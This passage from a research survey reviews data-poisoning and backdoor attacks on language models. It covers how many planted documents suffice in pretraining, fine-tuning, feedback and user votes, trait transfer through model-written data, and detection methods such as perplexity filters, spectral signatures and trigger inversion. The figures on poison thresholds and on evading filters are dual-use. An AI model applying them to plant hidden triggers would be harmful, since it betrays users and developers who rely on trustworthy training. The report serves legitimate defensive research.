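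The attack was again meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability that a model gives to the average token. Gibberish is improbable, so its perplexity is high. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

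The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The last column shows how many documents of that length would make up the 0.1 percent that Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
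| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents in the smallest model but succeeded with 250 in the largest. The 100 documents made up about 0.0014 percent of the smallest model's training data, almost nine times the share that the 250 made up in the largest model's. The share of poisoned text therefore can't explain the difference in outcome.

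The results also agree with the earlier gibberish experiments when both are measured in tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 planted tokens and worked with 420,000. Zhang and colleagues' attack clearly worked with a million but not with 100,000. The two teams used different planted text and models, so the agreement is only rough.

The number may stay constant because two effects cancel out. Larger models train on more clean text, which might weaken the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn something. This can't be the whole explanation, because even with model size fixed at 600 million parameters, the model learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of planted documents whether it trained on half, all or double the usual amount of text.

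In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also poisoned versions of Pythia saved a quarter of the way through its original training, halfway through and near the end. All three learned the backdoor about equally fast, although the last had already been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

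*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security threats, says the International AI Safety Report cited the finding as evidence against relying on dilution. Souly and colleagues go further and argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant the same small number of documents. Anthropic adds that the attacker's main obstacles are getting a page into the training set and designing a backdoor that survives post-training. The number of documents is a smaller obstacle, because someone who could guarantee that a developer would include one web page could make that page longer.

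### Where dilution still works

The share does seem to matter for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted. They then compared perplexity on clean text and found that the damage approximately followed a power law:

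Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the share of poisoned data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. A smaller share of poisoned data raises perplexity less.

Standard theory predicts that when the poisoned share of the data, ε, is small, the damage grows with an exponent of 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model starts at the lowest point of its error curve, where the curve is nearly flat, so the error grows with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to rare examples that carry a lot of information, which the standard theory doesn't account for.

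Each of their comparisons used a fixed amount of training text, so the experiments don't separate the effect of the poison's share of the text from the effect of the number of poisoned documents as well as Souly and colleagues' do. But the result makes sense, because all the clean text trains the same general abilities that the poison is meant to damage.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation of why backdoors need so little data. They compared models with fixed features and models that learn their own, and calculated how strong a trigger must be, meaning how much it changes the input, when the poisoned share π is small:

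- Fixed features: strength proportional to 1 ÷ π^(1/2)
- Learned features: strength proportional to 1 ÷ π^(1/4)

If the share of poisoned data falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be ten times stronger in a model with fixed features but only about three times stronger in one that learns its features. A model that learns its features can develop a feature that responds specifically to the trigger. The proof covers a single artificial neuron, and the experiments used simulated data and small images. The calculation depends only on the share of poisoned data and assumes unlimited data, so it can't explain why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant in language models.

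### Fine-tuning, and what clean training removes

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chatbot model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's fine-tuning service. The success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, so the planted share of the largest dataset was less than 0.1 percent.

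"Near-constant" in the paper's title is accurate, because the number does rise slightly. For Llama, the researchers fitted this formula to the attack success rate:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of planted examples. According to the formula, an 80 percent success rate requires about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so this one is not a reliable guide to much larger datasets.

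The number also depends on how the developer trains the model, so there is no single threshold even for one model and one behaviour. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of planted examples needed to pass 80 percent fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters.

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued pretraining it on clean text. The trigger's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 later clean examples reduced the success rate almost to zero.

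They also simulated safety training on a small scale by fine-tuning the language-switching models to answer in English even when the question was in German. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30 percent in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, these examples directly corrected the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training does this for harmful requests, but a developer would have no reason to train against a behaviour nobody suspects.

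Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of backdoors and did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training. The 250-document result is strong evidence about how a model first learns a backdoor, but it doesn't establish that 250 web pages could compromise a finished product. The behaviour in the 72 models was also easy to learn, since they only had to produce random text, and a more complex behaviour might need more examples.

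### A harmful action that survived post-training

The agents that Hu and colleagues trained on poisoned pretraining data did go through full post-training, and the planted behaviour was more complex: a harmful action on the user's machine. These are the results after the last stage of training, with 0.1 percent of the pretraining data poisoned:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger: at least one success in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger: single try | Rare string: at least one success in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
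|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the runs often differed widely. With the ordinary trigger, for example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's 32-try rate ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent. The figures are also for the more effective of two kinds of planted text. With the other kind, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2 percent with the ordinary trigger.

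The researchers report the 32-try rate because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. This rate can't be calculated from the single-try rate alone. If every request were equally likely to set off the action, a single-try rate of 10.9 percent would produce at least one success in 32 tries on 1 − (1 − 0.109)³² ≈ 97.5 percent of requests. The measured rate was 51.9 percent, so the model must have been much more likely to act on some requests than on others.

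Models of all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poisoned text, so extra poison can't explain why the larger models were more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But the smaller models also trained on far more text per parameter, which may account for part of the difference.

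Smaller amounts of poison had much less effect. In a single run with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, 2,500 documents (0.0005 percent of the data) gave a 32-try rate of 1.4 percent with the trigger and zero without it. Five runs used 250 documents, the number that was enough to cause gibberish, and covered all three model sizes and both kinds of trigger. The agents did not take the action in any of them.

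These smaller runs don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour. With the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, the 32-try rate was 0.6 percent in the smallest model, 20.8 percent in the middle one and 0.8 percent in the largest. The models were trained on different amounts of clean text, but neither model size nor the share of poison explains that pattern. Each figure comes from a single run, and even with the full 0.1 percent of poison, the rate ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 percent across the three runs of the largest model.

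### Why planted preferences faded

Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size. Besides estimating how many planted comments would reach a training set, they trained models on text that favoured one of two rival companies or products. The attack had no trigger. They then checked how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. With 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the preference shifted by these amounts compared with a clean model:

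| Model size (parameters) | Shift after pretraining (percentage points) | Shift after clean fine-tuning (percentage points) | Share of the shift retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The pretraining results fit a rule based on the number of planted tokens better than one based on their share of the training data. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw more planted text at the same share. At 0.01 percent, the 65-million-parameter model saw about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001 percent, the 709-million-parameter model saw about 284,000, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The effect was about the same even though the share was ten times lower.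 The two models also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token number, but it suggests that the constant-number pattern isn't limited to attacks that use triggers.

Fine-tuning then removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived best in their larger models. One possible reason is that clean post-training data doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on it is unlikely to change the model's response to that trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning can, however, affect what a model writes about any company, so it can weaken a general preference.

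But the trigger alone can't explain which planted behaviours survive post-training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, planted preferences without a trigger survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while compliance with harmful requests, which did have a trigger, did not. What post-training teaches must matter too. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but nothing in Hu and colleagues' post-training discouraged the action they had planted.

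Some of the apparent fading may also reflect a change in test format rather than a lost preference. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same format as the planted text, but tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning had the opposite effect. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-try rate rose from 30.2 to 92.0 percent when fine-tuning taught it the format in which agents receive requests.

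The two studies also measured different things. A rate based on 32 tries can reveal a behaviour that a model shows only occasionally, while an average preference can hide it. The model sizes barely overlap, since Graf and colleagues' largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and Hu and colleagues' smallest had 0.6 billion. To find out which difference matters, researchers would need to plant the same preference with and without a trigger in the same models, then test them in the same format.

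### What happens in larger models

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. In a training set of 11 trillion tokens, the size mentioned at the start of this report, 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000004 percent. That is about one-fortieth of the lowest share at which Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents work. Nothing in their results suggests that the attack would suddenly stop working at lower shares, but the experiments don't rule that out.

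Researchers have tested larger models by fine-tuning them, which costs far less than pretraining. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. But Zhang and colleagues cite a study of poisoned human feedback that found no clear link between size and vulnerability. In their own experiments, only the attack that extracted private text clearly worked better on larger models. Fine-tuning an already trained model on a small dataset can't show whether trillions of clean tokens would dilute poison in pretraining.

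Zhang and colleagues suggest that large developers could answer the question themselves by planting harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data at several rates, then checking which ones still work after post-training. This would test the real pipeline at full size and add little to the cost of a planned training run. The planted behaviours would have to be safe even if an outsider discovered the triggers, so developers would learn less about harmful behaviours, which safety training is more likely to counteract.

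## Can poison enter through fine-tuning, feedback or model-written data?

Poison planted in a later stage of training has fewer stages to survive than poison in pretraining data, and it is mixed with far less data. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned their models on 24,500 examples, so a single example was 0.004 percent of the set. Each document that Souly and colleagues planted was about 0.0000006 percent of their largest pretraining set, a share more than 6,000 times smaller.

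These sets are small because people write or check many of the examples, and their time is expensive. An outsider can't add examples to these sets just by putting up a web page, but some are fairly open. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) report in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that one large public collection of instructions invited anyone to submit examples, that Google trained FLAN-PaLM on more than a thousand public datasets, and that OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts that customers had typed into its website.

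### Instruction data

Wan and colleagues tried to make a model treat a text as positive whenever the text mentioned a chosen name, even if it was hostile. They fine-tuned T5, an older Google language model, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, and spread 100 planted examples over five of them. They then tested it on thirteen tasks it had not trained on, such as detecting hate speech.

When the planted examples had false labels, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8 percent of the negative texts containing the name. With correct labels, it misclassified 55.6 percent, and increasing the number of correctly labeled examples to 400 raised this only to 77.6 percent. Accuracy on other texts didn't change. Someone who contributes to a set of film reviews could therefore affect how the finished model classifies threats or insults, which isn't possible with a classifier trained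 for only one task.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at every task when the name appeared, which worked much better when they spread the poison across more training tasks. They planted 756 examples each time. When all of them were in two of the 756 training tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points when the name was present, compared with 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When the same number of examples was spread over dozens of tasks, scores fell by more than 40 points. An outsider who can reach only one contributed dataset would therefore have much less influence than one who can reach many.

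These results are from 2023, but later studies have needed a fairly similar number of poisoned examples. Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning set included 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. Poisoning 2 percent of these, or 90 examples, made newer models comply with more than 90 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues needed a similar number for GPT-3.5-turbo.

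The effect of model size is less clear. Larger models were easier to poison in Wan and colleagues' first experiment and somewhat harder in their second. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several published attacks on current open models in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. The attacks' success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with size.

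### Human preferences

A person who rates answers has less control than one who writes them, because the rater can only choose between two model-written answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) uses a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons to simulate a dishonest rater who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better.

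The reward model was easy to corrupt. An unpoisoned model preferred the safer answer in 73 percent of test pairs. A model trained with 212 false comparisons (0.5 percent) preferred it in about 43 percent of pairs when the trigger was present and about 74 percent when it was absent. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) likewise reports that a poisoned reward model is hard to recognise from its evaluation scores.

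Corrupting the finished chatbot required poisoning about 5 percent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. It took that many because the attacker neither writes nor rates any answers during reinforcement learning, when the chatbot learns from the reward model's scores. The chatbot learns the backdoor only if it happens to write harmful answers to prompts with the trigger and the reward model scores those answers clearly higher than safe ones. More poison makes both more likely by adding prompts with the trigger and making the reward model more confident in its mistake. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the training method tolerates some false ratings because honest raters often disagree.

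They infer that the share of false comparisons matters more than the number, because the attack worked less well when the model trained twice on data with 3 percent poison than when it trained once on data with 5 percent. But seeing the same comparison twice isn't the same as seeing two different ones. They also kept the dataset the same size, whereas Souly and colleagues varied it for fine-tuning, so the question remains open.

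An attacker who can alter only the ratings may need to poison more than 5 percent of them. In their main experiments, Rando and Tramèr first fine-tuned the chatbot on the preferred answers from the same poisoned dataset, so two stages of training used poisoned data. They say the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data. However, Sanderson and colleagues used comparisons from the same source and found that poisoning up to 5 percent of them had almost no effect on its own.

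The reward model thus gives some protection, which developers lose if they train without one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. With DPO, Sanderson and colleagues needed to falsify only 2 percent of the comparisons for the trigger to work every time in their smallest model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can score answers by rule, for example by checking a mathematical result. An attacker then has no human comparisons to falsify, but could still tamper with the problems or the correct results.

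### Votes from ordinary users

Some developers also train on users' votes, such as a thumbs up or down. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one ordinary user could change the model for everyone by voting. The user can't write the model's answers, so they must get the model to produce a false statement and then vote for it.

The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker, and then asked it new questions. In some tests it chose between a true and a false answer, and in others it wrote its own:

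| What the attacker promoted | Chose the false or insecure option | Wrote it in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65% (5% before the attack) | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before the attack) | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice results make the attack on facts look stronger than it is, since people rarely offer a chatbot two answers to choose from. Even 2,000 malicious votes out of 5,000 didn't make the model state the false facts unprompted. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it did so in 16 percent of answers, but no single user is likely to supply half of a product's feedback. Insecure code is a more realistic danger. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write both safe and unsafe versions of the code, so the votes only had to change which one it was more likely to write.

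The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 percent of the time. The training method also mattered. Hillel and colleagues call the results with DPO comparable, but they report an effect of only 11 percent on multiple-choice questions.

In the simulation, the developer trains on votes without screening them. Commercial developers may have safeguards that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test. A limit on how many votes from one account enter the training data would be fairly easy to add.

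### Poisoning two stages at once

A backdoor planted in fine-tuning data usually has to survive preference training. Sanderson and colleagues tested whether backdoors do so in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Clean preference training cut the backdoor's success rate from more than 90 percent to almost zero in every model, whether it used DPO or a reward model.

They then poisoned both stages, using the same trigger. These are results for the smallest model, trained with DPO:

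| Refusal examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the percentages together and conclude that splitting a total of 1.5 percent poisoned data between the stages works better than putting it all in one. But the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. Half a percent of the refusal examples is about 23 examples, while 1 percent of the comparisons is about 425, if the researchers used the whole dataset. The advantage of splitting is larger when counted in examples, because 23 poisoned refusals halved the number of false comparisons needed for a perfect score, from about 850 to 425.

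With a reward model, neither kind of poison worked alone, but the two together worked in all but the smallest model. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore conclude that both are safe and still end up with a backdoored model.

Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, but one of their experiments suggests that it protects better than that. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter model, trained it on clean comparisons with DPO, and then trained it again with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return. Poisoned comparisons can apparently preserve a backdoor if they come straight after the poisoned fine-tuning, but in this test they didn't restore one after clean training.

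Unrelated attackers are also unlikely to help each other much. When the two stages had different triggers, the backdoors worked largely independently, and the one planted later dominated when both triggers were present. An outsider would have to plant the same trigger in two separate datasets to benefit from poisoning both stages.

### Traits hidden in model-written data

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. In this process, called distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up a trait of the teacher from text that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher that prefers a certain animal writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers filter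 out anything that refers to the animal. A student trained on the remaining numbers comes to prefer the same animal.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation assumes that the teacher and student models started from the same parameters. Training the teacher to like owls shifts its parameters in some direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it generates. To imitate those numbers, the student's parameters have to shift in a similar direction, so it also comes to like owls. For a student that started from different parameters, the numbers may have no connection with owls.

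Researchers disagree about how strict this condition is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the models must share their starting parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between models from two public families, OLMo and Qwen. Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference:

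| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

An increase of a point or two is easy to miss in a smaller experiment, which may explain part of the disagreement. An increase that small would also be of little use to an attacker. Most of these models were tiny by current standards, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained for so long that it got worse at ordinary language.

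Shared starting parameters mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage in that setting when teacher and student started as the same model. But an outsider who publishes a dataset normally supplies only text, and the developer chooses the teacher that provides the probabilities.

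Subliminal learning could help an outsider when a developer builds on a public model. The outsider could give a copy of that model some trait and publish text written by the copy, and a filter that searches the text for the trait would find nothing. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that backdoors can also pass between models this way. The paper also cites evidence that the effect depends on the few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Ignoring those tokens in training mostly stops the transfer, but finding them requires some idea of which trait to look for.

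A simpler precaution is to avoid fine-tuning a model on text written by another version of itself. This doesn't remove the risk entirely. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which can carry more meaning than numbers. Attackers would have imprecise control over the result, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that student models often pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones.

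### Published datasets and models

An outsider can also publish a whole dataset, or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters), and wait for developers to download it. The hosting site Hugging Face offers more than 100,000 public datasets, according to Fendley and colleagues. In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make coding agents act against their users. An attacker could, for example, gain remote code execution, the ability to run programs on someone else's computer. An agent can run the harmful code that a chatbot with the same backdoor could only write.

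Publishing a tampered checkpoint is model poisoning, which gives the attacker more control than data poisoning. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a capable agent without any poisoned data, and that frontier AI agents can find such edits by looking for unusual parameters. That check may work less well on a backdoor learned from a poisoned dataset, because ordinary training changes many parameters.

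Developers who download both a model and a dataset need to check both, and then check the fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning seldom stopped attacks from another. They also found that harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, so a model that refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning hasn't necessarily been poisoned.

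## Can poisoned data or a poisoned model be detected?

A developer can look for poisoning in the training data, in the finished model, or in the model's behaviour while people use it, depending largely on what they can access. Someone who downloads a public model usually can't see its training data, and a customer who uses a model over the internet can't inspect its parameters. Comparing hashes reveals changes to a known file, but most poison is new material with no trusted original to compare it with.

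### Filters for unusual text

The simplest filters look for training examples that differ from the rest. For text, a common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the words a low probability. Inserting a trigger into an ordinary sentence may raise the sentence's perplexity.

*BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on Hindi text classifiers. The researchers put a trigger and a false label on 10 percent of the training texts. The trigger was a rare word in one attack and a natural-sounding sentence in the other. The filter deleted every text whose perplexity was higher than that of 95 percent of a clean sample. When they retrained the classifiers on the remaining texts, the average attack success rate fell from 53 to 28 percent for the rare word and from 62 to 35 percent for the sentence.

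The filter helped, but a backdoor that works a third of the time is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying. The results also depended on which language model measured the perplexity. When the trigger was a sentence, filtering with Llama-2 cut the success rate to 26 percent, while the older GPT-2 cut it only to 42 percent. Gemma-2B worked best when the trigger was a rare word. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could filter with all three models, but that would delete more clean text.

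Filters did much worse on the kind of fine-tuning data that ordinary users contribute. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions, not to plant a backdoor. The researchers tested ten filter set-ups, nine using anomaly detectors and one using a language model to judge quality.

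They scored each set-up by its precision, the share of flagged examples that were planted, and its recall, the share of planted examples that it flagged. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect filter scores 1. For the best set-up it was:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.369 × 0.388 ÷ (0.369 + 0.388) ≈ 0.378

The best filter missed about 61 percent of the poisoned examples, and five of the ten set-ups found none. Another set-up caught 40 percent, but only 2 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than picking examples at random from this dataset.

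The two studies measured different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them makes sense. Layek and colleagues inserted foreign material into texts that other people had written. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker contributed complete examples that resembled ordinary ones on the same subject, so a filter had little to detect. In February 2026, Draganov and colleagues reported that some poisoned data survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

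### Looking at what the network learned

A planted picture may look normal to a filter and still stand out in the features that a trained network computes from it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to clean a training set:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For every training picture in a class, record the features from one of the network's later layers as a list of numbers.
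3. Subtract the class average from each list.
4. Find the direction, v, in which the resulting lists vary most.
5. Score each picture by how far it lies along that direction: score = ((features − class average) · v)².
6. Delete the highest-scoring pictures in each class and train a new network from scratch.

The method works because the network has learned to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the class. The planted pictures therefore share a large value that the clean pictures lack, which becomes the main source of variation within the class. Variation along the main direction rose by 35 percent when Tran and colleagues planted aeroplanes among the birds in CIFAR-10, and by 85 percent when they planted cars among the cats. The same calculation failed on the raw pixels, because ordinary pictures differ so much that the trigger adds little to the variation.

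Tran and colleagues could make a network misclassify more than 90 percent of pictures that carried the trigger by planting 250 pictures in CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 clean training pictures in each of its ten classes. Their detection method removed many of the planted pictures, and often all of them. The retrained network misclassified triggered pictures at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's.

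The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of planted pictures. The method then deletes one and a half times that number from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 250, it deletes 3,750 pictures, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Losing 7 percent of the data is acceptable for many purposes, but a defender who guesses high to be safe loses more clean pictures.

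Tran and colleagues also proved when the method must succeed. If planted examples make up a share ε of a class, the two groups can be separated whenever

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

where σ is an upper limit on how widely each group spreads in any direction. At a share of 5 percent, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. At 0.1 percent, they have to be about 77σ apart. The method can work at smaller distances than the proof requires, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find: a few examples contribute little to the overall variation unless they are extreme.

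An attacker can also keep the groups close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on correctly labelled planted pictures whose features closely resembled those of clean ones. Each test included 100 planted pictures, and the defence searched only the class that contained them and could flag 135 pictures. In most tests, it flagged none of the planted ones.

Activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), also relies on the network's internal values. It uses them to group the examples in each class and looks for a class that splits in two, as "bird" might if some of its pictures were really aeroplanes. Researchers have since applied the spectral method to other kinds of data, such as computer code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). Both methods compare examples that share a label,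 but pretraining text has no labels, so a developer would need some other way to group the documents.

### Why 250 documents are hard to find

Even a very good filter struggles when poison is extremely rare. Suppose a pretraining set contains 300 million documents, and an outsider planted 250 of them, the number that was enough to cause gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Suppose also that a filter catches 95 percent of the planted documents, or about 238. This is what the developer gets at different rates of false alarm:

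| Share of clean documents wrongly flagged | Clean documents flagged | Planted documents among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 million | 1 in 63,000 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.0001% | 300 | 44 in 100 |

Layek and colleagues set their cut-off to flag about 5 percent of clean text. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 63,000 flagged documents to find one that was planted. The filter would have to flag only one in a million clean documents for nearly half of the flagged documents to be planted.

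The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags without reading it. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, this would remove a twentieth of the clean text and leave about 12 planted documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. So a filter with very low precision can still stop an attack if its recall is high. The attacker could respond by planting more documents. To have 250 remain after filtering, they would need to plant 5,000 if the filter's recall were 95 percent, but only about 410 if it were the 39 percent that Furukawa and Oprea measured.

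Planted documents are easier to find when the developer knows where the text came from. Suppose the developer has reason to suspect only pages with user comments, which make up 3 million of the 300 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of these pages produces 3,000 false alarms. About one flagged document in 14 is planted, and a small team could read all the flagged documents.

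### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has only the finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger from it, a method called trigger inversion. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version for image classifiers. The idea is that a small sticker is enough to make a backdoored model assign any picture to the target class, while getting a clean model to assign every picture to one class normally takes a much larger change.

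For each class, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures of every other class to that class, and then compares the patches' sizes. Suppose a model has ten classes, and nine of the patches cover between 90 and 120 pixels while the tenth covers 12. The tenth patch is probably close to the trigger, and its class is the attacker's target.

This method requires the model's parameters, some correctly labelled pictures and a fair amount of computing, but not the training data. It also assumes that the trigger is small and that most classes have no backdoor. The basic search can miss a trigger that works only on pictures from certain classes, so Wang and colleagues proposed a modified version for that case. An unusually small patch doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model, because a natural trojan can produce one too.

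Language models are much harder to search for triggers. A program can adjust a pixel's colour gradually and see whether the patch is improving, but it can't change one word gradually into another. A chatbot also has no short list of classes to check. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a five-token trigger has about 3 × 10²² (32,000⁵) possible forms.

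### Four years of competitions

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that also studied natural trojans. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced it in 2019 and started work in 2020. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI focused on finished models because many organisations get models from other companies or public sites and never see the training data.

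In each round, research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on a mix of clean and backdoored models. NIST hosted a public leaderboard that outside teams could also enter. The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and moved on to text classifiers and question answering in 2021. Later rounds covered object detection, malware detection, game-playing agents, network traffic and, in April 2024, large language models.

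Teams relied mainly on two approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. It is fast and did best on small models, provided the team had a reference set of similar models to learn from. On large models it became much less accurate, because the backdoor's effect on the parameters was too small to stand out from normal variation. Trigger inversion needed far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

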